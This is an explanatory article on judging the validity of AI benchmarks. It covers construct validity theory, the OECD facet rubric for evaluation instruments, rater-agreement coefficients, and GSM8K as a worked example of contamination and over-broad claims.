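# Judging the validity of AI benchmarks and evaluation campaigns

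## What it means for an AI test to be valid

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers can use to compare systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators look at them too. They all draw conclusions from the scores, such as that the model reasons well or that a hospital could safely use it with patients. A benchmark is valid to the extent that its scores support these conclusions, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

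Medical advice is a well-documented case. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass medical licensing exams, and some people have proposed chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that proposal in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. The researchers gave participants written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than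 the control group.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 MedQA licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly cleared the 60% pass mark, but in several cases where a model scored above 80%, the people using it scored below 20%. The MedQA result therefore supports the claim that a model can pick the right answer when a question lays out the facts, but not that it can help a person at home who has to work out which facts to mention. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. All three models date from 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

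### Benchmarks, competitions and campaigns

Benchmarks are one of several kinds of AI test. *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) uses "evaluation instrument" to cover benchmarks, competitions, tests and evaluation standards, and its examples also include datasets. The paper sets out a rubric that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) commissioned, which describes any instrument by 18 attributes, or facets.

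A competition is an event in which organisers set a task and a date, then rank the systems that teams enter. One example is RoboCup, where teams of humanoid robots play football. An evaluation campaign tests several systems under one protocol and is often run by an institute over months or years. National metrology institutes, which are responsible for their countries' measurement standards, run many of these campaigns.

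The categories overlap a good deal. Cohn and colleagues list the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as a test, a benchmark and a competition. They list ImageNet as a competition, though many researchers know it mainly as a collection of labelled images. A dataset becomes a benchmark once someone fixes a scoring rule for it, and a campaign can include a benchmark or a competition.

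### Constructs, and the evidence that a test measures them

Some properties of an AI system can be observed directly. For example, a tester can measure how accurately a model answers the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook by asking it those questions and counting the correct answers. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls such a property a criterion. Other properties, such as mathematical reasoning, can't be observed directly, so a tester has to infer them from performance on some set of problems. Psychologists call a property of this second kind a construct.

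Most well-known benchmarks are meant to measure constructs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The task and metric are concrete, and construct validity concerns whether they reveal much about the phenomenon.

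The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains the idea with an invented example. Suppose that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use this correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if the psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

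More evidence can help distinguish anxiety from ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. That pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely. No single correlation is decisive, and the conclusion also depends on the current theory of anxiety, which has to explain both the correlations that appear and the absence of others.

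AI researchers have taken over much of the vocabulary that grew up around this kind of argument. The usual terms, applied to an imagined benchmark for reading comprehension, are:

- Content validity: the questions cover all the important parts of the construct. If "reading" includes contracts and news reports, a benchmark made of short stories falls short.
- Ecological validity: the test resembles the settings where people will use the system, with long and untidy documents if that is what they will give it.
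- Predictive validity: scores forecast a later outcome, such as how many mistakes the system makes when an insurer uses it to read claims.
- Convergent validity: scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of reading comprehension.
- Discriminant validity: scores do not track tests of something else, such as general knowledge, too closely.

Cronbach and Meehl had a shorter list of four types: predictive, concurrent (like predictive, but with the outcome collected at about the same time as the score), content and construct. By the 1990s the psychologist Samuel Messick thought such lists had done some harm, because they let a test publisher offer one type of validity in place of another. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued for a single concept of validity, an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions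 people take based on it. On this view validity belongs to the meaning of the score, so a test is never simply "valid". The judgement also covers the social consequences of using the test.

Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores partly reflect something other than the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose underestimates what poor readers know about history, and a comprehension test overestimates the ability of pupils who already know the passage. The AI counterpart of the second example is data contamination, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The rubric's coverage and specificity facets correspond closely to Messick's two threats.

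People can disagree about which skills are irrelevant to a test, as Messick admitted. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of "mathematical power" is meant to measure, because American mathematics teachers had defined that term to include communication. A rater therefore needs to know what a benchmark's designers wanted to measure before judging whether its scores reflect other skills, and some designers don't state this.

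Messick's position is now close to the official one in educational and psychological testing. The main reference in that field is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The *Standards* use the term "types of validity evidence" instead of "types of validity", and they advise against the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because a statement about validity should name an interpretation and a use. Salaudeen and colleagues note that not everyone accepts this view, and they keep five separate forms of validity for AI.

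Part I of the *Standards* has three chapters, on validity, on reliability and precision, and on fairness. Cohn and colleagues borrowed this division for the facets of their rubric. Roughly, the validity facets concern what an instrument measures, the reliability facets (which they call "consistency") how it measures, and the fairness facets whom it measures. The division fits a little awkwardly, because the rubric assigns its values to the instrument, while in the *Standards* validity belongs to a particular use of the scores.

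### Stable scores that mislead

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same score when the same system takes it again. Reliability is easy to mistake for validity, and an invented example shows the difference.

A reading benchmark might have 200 questions, each with a passage and four possible answers, where the answers to 120 of the questions are common knowledge. A system that knows a lot but cannot use the passages would get those 120 right and guess about 20 of the other 80 correctly. It would score about 70%, and five runs might give 68, 71, 70, 72 and 69%. These scores are fairly stable, but anyone who concludes from them that the system understands 70% of what it reads is wrong, since it understands none of it. Another thousand runs would make the estimate of its score more precise but would not correct this mistake. Removing the passages would reveal the mistake, because the score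 would stay about the same.

In measurement theory, the variation between runs is random error, and the 120 easy questions cause systematic error. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this theory to the scoring of machine-written text and links low validity to systematic error, which moves the observed score away from what the test is supposed to measure.

Real benchmarks have this problem too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. On one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38%. Under a fixed scoring rule, they would get the same score every time, but it reflects no skill at booking flights. Reliability still matters, because a score that jumps by 30 points between runs can't support much of a claim.

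### Why raters are necessary, and how to measure their agreement

A laboratory can estimate a test's reliability by running it again, but much of validity has no similar procedure. A rater, who in some studies is a language model, has to read the documentation and the questions, then judge whether the questions cover the subject and whether some other skill affects the score. Raters work from a written rubric so that others can repeat the judgement. Cohn and colleagues found that organisers had often published too little detail to show what their test measured, and that some popular tests were described in one source as measuring performance on a task and in another as measuring a general capability.

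Since so much rests on judgement, careful studies have two or more raters work independently and then compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of answers that match. The trouble is that raters who guess will also match some of the time, so statisticians subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the most common version for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each option. If both raters answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, the expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

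This version can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall under one option. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53. Because 52 of those 53 were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. With the same number of agreements split evenly between "yes" and "no", it was 0.77.

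The Brennan–Prediger variant avoids this by setting chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of options, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.25 for four. The table gives both coefficients for the eye data and for two imaginary raters who never look at the case and say "yes" at random nine times in ten.

| Ratings | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (Cohen) | Cohen's kappa | Brennan–Prediger |
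|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 eyes, agreements nearly all "yes" | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 60 eyes, agreements evenly split | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Two raters answering at random, 90% "yes" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

People like the variant because of the result in the top row. *A dataset on survey designs and quality of social and behavioral science surveys* uses it because its coders' ratings so often piled up under one category. The same happens on some facets of the AI rubric, where nearly every instrument gets the same value. But as the bottom row shows, two people who have learned that the answer is usually "yes" can get a respectable 0.64 without reading anything. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which reviews the dispute, concludes that the coefficients suit different questions and that researchers should not choose between them after seeing which gives the most favorable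 result.

The Brennan–Prediger value also depends on the number of options. Agreement of 80% gives a value of 0.60 with two options and 0.73 with four. With more than two raters, Cohen's kappa doesn't apply, and Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for unordered categories and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales or missing ratings.

Many papers call agreement above 0.41 "moderate" and agreement above 0.61 "substantial". Caban points out that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.67 in exploratory work and 0.80 where a score is used to decide whether a system goes into use, though the 0.80 is his own proposal. For comparison, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had reviewers judge 46 benchmark papers twice and got a mean Brennan–Prediger value of 0.524. On a two-option question, that would mean matching answers about 76% of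 the time.

Perfect agreement between raters shows only that their ratings are reliable. The raters can still all be wrong, for example if they rely on the same misleading paper. Showing that the ratings are correct would require comparing them with a gold standard, and none exists for questions such as whether a benchmark fairly represents common-sense reasoning.

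## The six validity facets and their values

Cohn and colleagues developed their rubric as part of the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project, which tries to describe what AI systems can do, task by task, and so how people and machines might complement each other. For this, the OECD needed to know what existing AI tests measure. As Cohn and colleagues explained at a workshop in July 2022, the OECD invited and funded them to analyse the range of benchmarks and competitions. They decided to describe the tests by a common set of attributes instead of sorting them by subject area.

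Cohn and colleagues looked for a ready-made set of attributes in AI research but found none. Researchers had written about realism, coverage and reproducibility, but usually under other names and for a single test. Psychological testers had treated such attributes more systematically, so Cohn and colleagues wrote new facets that borrow some terms and concepts from the *Standards*. They arrived at 18 facets by repeatedly revising the list as they rated their first few instruments. No theory implies that there should be 18, or that six of them should concern validity.

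Each facet has two to four permitted values, and for some values the rater must add a short explanation. Many facets have a preferred value. In a later OECD chapter, which extends the work from 23 instruments to 36, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo explain that a preferred value suggests how designers could improve a test, all else being equal. Facets without a preferred value only help people sort tests. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro, who applied the rubric to evaluation campaigns in a companion chapter, mention desirable values for four of the six validity facets: capability, reference, coverage and specificity.

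### Purpose

The purpose facet records why a test exists. RESEARCH means its makers wanted to encourage research or development, CONFORMITY means they wanted to certify whether a system meets some level or standard, and OTHER covers any other purpose. The SAT competition falls under RESEARCH because it exists to improve SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. A test that medical software must pass before a company may sell it would fall under CONFORMITY. A hospital's own test for choosing between two products could go under OTHER.

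The matching idea in test theory is intended use. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares research benchmarks to a compass and tests of readiness to a certificate. He traces the contrast to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 separated formative evaluation, done during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, done at the end to judge whether it works. Mistakes in the two kinds tend to hurt different people. A misleading research score may lead a laboratory to waste a training run, while a misleading certificate can put an unready system in front of users who had no part in the test.

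The purpose facet records only what a test's makers intended, and that alone is little evidence of validity. A test meant to certify systems can do it badly, and people often base decisions on research benchmarks that were never meant to support them. Koyejo argues that "compass" and "certificate" are claims about which decisions a score may support, not properties of a dataset.

Raters still need to know a benchmark's purpose. *Validity*, the first chapter of the *Standards*, gives an example from schools. Researchers comparing pupils' achievement across states may properly include topics that some schools hardly teach, since they want to know about neglected topics too. A school deciding which pupils may graduate should test only what it has taught them. The same questions could be a good sample for the researchers and a poor one for the school. Purpose is therefore a description that other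 facets depend on, and it would help if raters also recorded how people use the scores now.

### Capability

The next judgement is whether a test measures only how well a system does a task (TASK-PERFORMANCE) or measures a more general ability as well (CAPABILITY). The rubric's examples of tasks are protein folding and credit scoring, and its examples of capabilities are handling negation and understanding object permanence (that an object still exists when it is out of sight).

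This is close to the difference between a criterion and a construct. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* makes a similar distinction in educational testing, between assessing a performance for its own sake and assessing it as a sign of competence.

CAPABILITY is the preferred value because it supports wider conclusions. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo warn that a TASK-PERFORMANCE test alone cannot support conclusions about a system's capabilities. In an earlier OECD chapter, Hernández-Orallo argued that skills and task performance must develop from abilities, unless someone has specifically programmed them in. If so, a good measure of an ability should help predict performance on many tasks, including untested ones.

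Capabilities are hard to separate from specific tasks in practice. Cohn and colleagues admit that recognising objects in pictures could count as a visual capability or as a specific task. In robotics, Avrin similarly separates task benchmarks from functionality benchmarks, which test a self-contained unit of capability such as a robot's ability to work out where it is. A functionality is too basic to achieve any goal by itself, whereas the capabilities in AI benchmarks, such as common sense, are often broader than any one task.

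The wording of the question also changed between the two versions of the rubric. In 2022 raters decided whether the test "is designed to also measure" a capability, but in the OECD chapter they decide whether it "can" measure one. Raters can answer the first question from the makers' stated aims, but they need evidence that the test works to answer the second. This matters because Cohn and Hernández-Orallo say that people could use a CAPABILITY test to draw conclusions about capabilities. If raters go by stated aims, a test can be rated CAPABILITY without evidence that it measures one.

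### Reference

Testers can report a result in its own terms (ABSOLUTE) or in comparison with something else, such as human performance (RELATIVE). Suppose a translation system gets 700 of 1,000 sentences right. Its ABSOLUTE score is 70%. If professional translators get 875 right, the system reaches 80% of the human level, which is a RELATIVE result. The rubric's preferred value is ABSOLUTE.

Educational testers call the two approaches criterion-referenced and norm-referenced. James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) describes how the contrast arose. The psychologist Robert Glaser had tested American bomber crews during the Second World War by comparing each trainee with earlier ones, which was a sensible way to fill a limited number of places. He later worked on teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score, so he learned nothing from comparing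 the students. In 1963 he proposed comparing each score with a clearly described body of knowledge instead. In Popham's example, pupils spend a year on 250 difficult words and then take a spelling test on a representative sample of them. A pupil's result could be reported as mastery of 90% of the words, which is criterion-referenced, or as the 78th percentile, which is norm-referenced.

Popham insists that the test itself is neither. The spelling test supports both statements, and only the interpretation differs. The rubric partly avoids this objection because raters record how testers report the results. But anyone who reads a leaderboard can turn ABSOLUTE scores into a ranking without changing the facet value.

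An ABSOLUTE score isn't necessarily criterion-referenced in Glaser's sense. "90% of these 250 words" has a clear meaning, but "90% on a common-sense benchmark" doesn't, because nobody has listed what common sense consists of. Messina and colleagues point out that when people write the answer key, human performance is 100% by definition, so even a plain accuracy figure measures how far a system agrees with those people.

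The ABSOLUTE reading is also not obviously the safer one. Koyejo cites a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same. The old test was therefore still useful for picking the best model, even though its accuracy figures would have led people to expect too much. Rankings can also mislead, for example when some developers train their models for the test more than others do.

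*Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* covers norms in a chapter on scores and scales, separate from its chapter on validity. This facet also seems to belong with scores and scales, because how testers report a score affects which conclusions people are likely to draw but is not evidence that those conclusions are correct.

### Coverage

For coverage, the rater decides whether the test's content is an unbiased sample of everything the test is meant to measure (REPRESENTATIVE, the preferred value) or a skewed one (BIASED). Popham's spelling test is REPRESENTATIVE if the teacher draws the words at random from the 250. Every rater agreed on BIASED for only two instruments, ImageNet and LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings for testing speech recognition. The LibriSpeech recordings come from audiobooks, and people reading aloud don't hesitate or interrupt each other as they do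 in conversation.

The facet guards against what Messick called construct underrepresentation, though the two ideas differ slightly. A test that included every part of the construct but in the wrong proportions would be BIASED even though nothing was missing.

Messick and the *Standards* treat underrepresentation as a matter of degree. Messick thought it affected all assessments, and according to *Validity*, nearly all tests leave out something that some potential users want measured. If that is right, a strict rater would call almost every test BIASED. A more lenient rater needs a threshold, which the definition doesn't supply.

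The value BIASED doesn't show how large a bias is. Suppose that 40% of the documents that lawyers read are court judgments. One benchmark for legal reading has no judgments, and another has 30%. Both are BIASED, but the second might be adequate for choosing a system for a law firm. Raters have to specify the bias in words, so anyone who reads the individual ratings can see this difference, but a count of BIASED tests leaves it out.

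Messick described two ways to decide what the sample should represent. Test designers can choose tasks according to what people do in a field, or according to what distinguishes experts from everyone else. For a test of medical diagnosis, the first approach would include many coughs and sore backs, and the second would include rare conditions that a weak doctor would miss. Either test could be REPRESENTATIVE by its own standard and BIASED by the other.

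Raters must also distinguish coverage, which concerns the test's subject matter, from partiality, a fairness facet that concerns whether the test favours some test-takers, for instance by suiting one technology or culture. A benchmark for spoken English that contains only American speakers has poor coverage. It is also PARTIAL if the task depends on a file format that only one company's software handles well. A single flaw can cause both problems, since the American recordings might also favour systems trained mainly on American speech. ImageNet was the only instrument that at least half of its raters called PARTIAL. Cohn and colleagues suggest that some sources of partiality only become apparent after people have used a test many times.

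### Specificity

For the specificity facet, results are SPECIFIC (the preferred value) if they reflect precisely what the test is meant to measure, and CONTAMINATED if other skills or tasks also affect them. CONTAMINATED does not refer to data contamination here. The facet is based on construct-irrelevant variance, which the *Standards* also call "construct contamination".

PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense, is an example of a CONTAMINATED test. It tests whether a system knows, for example, that a shoe can serve as a doorstop, but the questions are written in English, so the system must also understand the language. Raters often chose CONTAMINATED for PIQA and seven other language tests. Cohn and colleagues think this may be because even basic competence in a language requires many other skills. By contrast, a test of credit scoring that only reports how often a system's predictions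 about borrowers came true would be SPECIFIC.

A TASK-PERFORMANCE test is SPECIFIC almost by definition, and the rubric suggests that raters treat it that way. If the aim is to measure how well a system scores loan applications, any skill that helps it score them is relevant. Messick similarly argued that heavy reading demands in an exam do no harm if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that needs both reading and subject knowledge.

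The makers of a CONTAMINATED reading test could make it SPECIFIC without changing any questions, by claiming only that it measures accuracy on a certain set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The value SPECIFIC is therefore informative only alongside the capability value. Even a claim limited to the test's own tasks can be invalid if the scoring is faulty. For example, agents passed some airline-booking tasks by doing nothing, so those tasks were a poor measure even of performance on the tasks themselves.

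As with coverage, two values are too few for something that varies by degree. CONTAMINATED also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Messick separated irrelevant difficulty, which lowers scores, from irrelevant easiness, which raises them. A regulator would worry much more about irrelevant easiness in a safety test.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily make a test more specific. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo observe that millions of extra examples can improve coverage while making it harder to understand what each one contributes to the score.

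### Realism

Realism has four values. A TOY test is a simplified problem, such as rearranging a few coloured blocks on a grid. A GAMIFIED test is a complex game, such as StarCraft II. A REALISTIC test imitates real conditions in a simulation, laboratory or testing facility, for example by having a robot fetch things in a mock kitchen. A REAL-LIFE test happens in the real world.

The facet's values, including REAL-LIFE and REALISTIC, describe the conditions of the test, not the maturity of the system. The rubric's example of REAL-LIFE is a prototype chatbot that researchers try out on a real social network. A finished product that a laboratory tests in a simulator gets REALISTIC at most.

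The matching idea is ecological validity. Cohn and colleagues call for more tests in real-life settings, which they hope will encourage systems that work better there. Test theorists have been more wary of realism. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* treats the "authenticity" of a test as a claim that it leaves out nothing important, and "directness" as a claim that nothing irrelevant gets in. Designers still have to show that both claims are true. Messick warned that realistic tasks contain many contextual clues, some of which may help or hinder people for reasons unrelated to the construct. Realistic tasks also take a long time, so a test can include only a few of them and covers less.

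A test can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others, so the four values are not strictly steps on one scale. In the ROSE Challenge, which the French metrology institute ran from 2018 to 2022, robots weeded maize and beans in real fields. The weather and the furrows were unpredictable, but the organisers had sown the weeds by hand. In the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, the participants were ordinary members of the public but the illnesses were invented. For a program that people use to play chess, a game of chess is the real task.

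The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, shows the problem most clearly. Of four raters, two called it REALISTIC, one TOY and one REAL-LIFE. Its sentences are ordinary English about everyday things, such as a trophy that won't fit into a case, but hardly anyone needs software that only works out what "it" refers to. The raters may have been judging different aspects of the test. Separate ratings for the task, the setting and the people involved would probably work better than a single value.

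### The other 12 facets

The remaining facets make up the rubric's consistency and fairness groups.

| Group | Facet | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Judgeability | Who or what does the scoring | MANUAL, AUTOMATED, MIXED |
| Consistency | Containedness | Whether outside factors can affect the results | FULLY-CONTAINED, PARTIAL-INTERFERENCE, NOT-CONTAINED |
| Consistency | Reproducibility | Whether testers can run the same test again | NON-REPRODUCIBLE, STOCHASTIC, EXACT |
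| Consistency | Reliability | Whether the same system would get similar scores each time | RELIABLE, NON-RELIABLE, N/A |
| Consistency | Variation | Whether the items are fixed, altered or newly generated | FIXED, ALTERED, PROCEDURAL |
| Consistency | Adjustability | Whether testers can analyse or select items by features such as difficulty | UNSTRUCTURED, ABLATABLE, ADAPTIVE |
| Fairness | Antecedents | Whether the makers designed the test for AI or adapted a human test | CREATED, RETROFITTED |
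| Fairness | Ambition | Whether the test had short-term or long-term goals | SHORT, LONG |
| Fairness | Partiality | Whether the test favours some technologies, conditions or cultures | PARTIAL, IMPARTIAL |
| Fairness | Objectivity | How firmly the makers fixed the specification in advance | LOOSE, CUSTOMISED, FULLY-INDEPENDENT |
| Fairness | Progression | Whether the score covers one moment or development during the test | STATIC, DEVELOPMENTAL |
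| Fairness | Autonomy | Whether the system works alone, with others or as a part | AUTONOMOUS, COUPLED, COMPONENT |

Cohn and colleagues describe the grouping as rough, and some of these facets could just as well belong with validity. Hernández-Orallo argues that testers can't directly use human tests to measure AI, which makes antecedents relevant to what a score means. Autonomy is relevant too. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better alone than together with users, so an AUTONOMOUS test overstated how well they would do in COUPLED use. Ambition has little to do with treating test-takers equally.

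### A provisional rubric for comparing many tests

Cohn and colleagues describe the rubric as a "live endeavour" in which later versions can add, change or remove facets. They changed some descriptions and options partway through their own study, so the raters had to revisit their earlier ratings. Frequent changes would make it hard to combine results from different studies, so Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggest occasional reviews in response to requests from users. Each new version would have a number and a note of anything that no longer matches the old one.

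They also hope that raters will eventually use the facets to assess hundreds of the thousands of AI tests. Test makers could then compare their designs with others, developers could choose suitable tests, and policymakers could find gaps, such as a shortage of tests in which people and AI systems work together. They did not expect to find facet values that would suit every test.

Simple values are quick to assign and easy to count, so they suit people searching a catalogue. Someone who wants to know whether robotics tests have become more realistic over ten years can tolerate a few wrong or debatable ratings. The values are less useful to a developer choosing a single test, who needs to know how BIASED the test is and for what use. To find out, the developer has to read the raters' written explanations or look at the test itself.

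Later work has moved away from simple fixed values. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, rates the demands of individual questions on graded scales. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) compares whole approaches to testing by their goals, methods and research cultures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers a structured way to describe evaluations and deliberately avoids new taxonomies and rigid formats. Free descriptions leave more room for detail but are much harder to count across hundreds of tests.

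## Frameworks that judge the claim instead of the test

The OECD-commissioned rubric rates tests, whereas Messick and the *Standards* attach validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, nobody can judge a benchmark's coverage until someone states what they want to conclude from the scores.

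GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, is a useful example because people have drawn both narrow and very broad conclusions from it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The model has to work out how many are left.

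Cobbe and colleagues called GSM8K's word problems useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Model developers still use the benchmark, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes it as a test of "numerical and multi-step reasoning abilities". A high score could lead someone to claim that a model solves such word problems, that it reasons mathematically, or simply that it reasons.

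### Four levels between a concept and a score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels, a scheme they adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001). The table applies it to GSM8K, with an invented definition and score.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to a term | "Mathematical reasoning", as teachers, engineers and psychologists understand it |
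| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, chosen for a purpose | Turning a short story into two to eight arithmetic steps and carrying them out correctly |
| Measurement instrument | The tasks and the scoring rule | 1,000 test problems, with a point for each correct final answer |
| Measurements | The values that the instrument produces | 920 correct answers, or 92% |

A systematised concept can leave out something important from the background concept or include something irrelevant to it. The definition in the table leaves out geometry and proofs, so a mathematician would find it much too narrow. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that software engineers may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while cognitive scientists may want to compare it with human thinking. The two groups need different definitions of mathematical ability.

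Wallach and colleagues found that mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, usually lack an explicit definition of what they measure. The benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other even if neither contains a mistake.

The tasks or the scoring may not match the definition when the systematised concept is turned into an instrument. GSM8K is scored only on the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The answer key can also be wrong. In a sample problem printed in the paper, Tina's guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of her 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The official solution adds a stray 3 and gets 11, so the correct answer would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that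 fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. That could still be almost 20 of the 1,000 test problems, which matters when comparing models that score 97% and 98%.

Errors also arise between the instrument and the measurements, when someone runs the test. The EngGPT2 evaluators chose a version of GSM8K with better rules for finding the final answer in a long response, and used both a strict and a flexible rule. A laboratory with different rules could get a different score from the same responses. Cobbe and colleagues also gave their models a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark to handle arithmetic, so that scores don't depend on each tester's setup. Data contamination also belongs here, because remembering an answer is a different task from working it out.

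*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes such errors as "slippage" between the levels. In its example, researchers testing for stereotyping ask crowdworkers to label a system's outputs without first defining what counts as a stereotype, so each worker may have something different in mind.

Separating the levels lets people who can't read the code challenge the definition. Wallach and colleagues discuss a test for text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might notice that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which a software audit would not find. The levels also help explain conflicting results. If two tests share a definition but disagree, the fault probably lies in one of the instruments or in how someone used it. The disagreement may instead come from the definitions if they differ.

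### What each wider claim about GSM8K needs

Wallach and colleagues start from a concept and ask how to measure it well. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow starting from an existing benchmark and asking which claims it can support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, reduces their method to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. For example, accuracy in arithmetic may support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly the claim that it is intelligent.

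Salaudeen and colleagues ask for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. All claims need evidence that the test covers the relevant content and that the results hold in the settings the claim is about. A claim about a different measurable task also needs evidence that the score predicts performance on that task. A claim about a construct needs evidence that the test measures the construct and not something else.

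#### "The model solves such word problems"

GSM8K measures this directly, so the main question is whether a model does equally well on new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that human writers modelled on GSM8K. Phi, Mistral and some Llama models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no sign of a drop. Models more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the problems.

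*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that such a gap could also appear if the new problems were harder in ways their writers hadn't noticed. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers evidence that avoids this problem. Its contamination check flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples in four small open models. The researchers then redefined the arithmetic operators, which changed the solutions but not the wording, numbers or difficulty of the problems. The check flagged none of the altered samples, so the models had probably seen the original text in training.

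Unfamiliar wording also lowers scores somewhat. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems while keeping the intended calculation and answer, and average accuracy fell by 3.6% for GPT models and 4.8% for Llama models. The narrow claim therefore looks sound for a model that has also done well on fresh problems, though its GSM8K score may be a few points too high.

Suppose a company instead wants to claim that a model will check its invoices accurately. The company would need to show that models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes on invoices, but it wouldn't need a theory of mathematical reasoning. Here Salaudeen and colleagues follow the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that the evidence a test needs depends on its use.

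#### "The model reasons mathematically"

This claim is about a construct, so it needs a definition of that construct and then several kinds of evidence. The parts of the test should correspond to the parts of mathematical reasoning, such as choosing the right operations and keeping track of intermediate results. GSM8K scores should agree with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning and depend little on unrelated things. On the last point, Wallach and colleagues cite the worrying result that some mathematics scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data.

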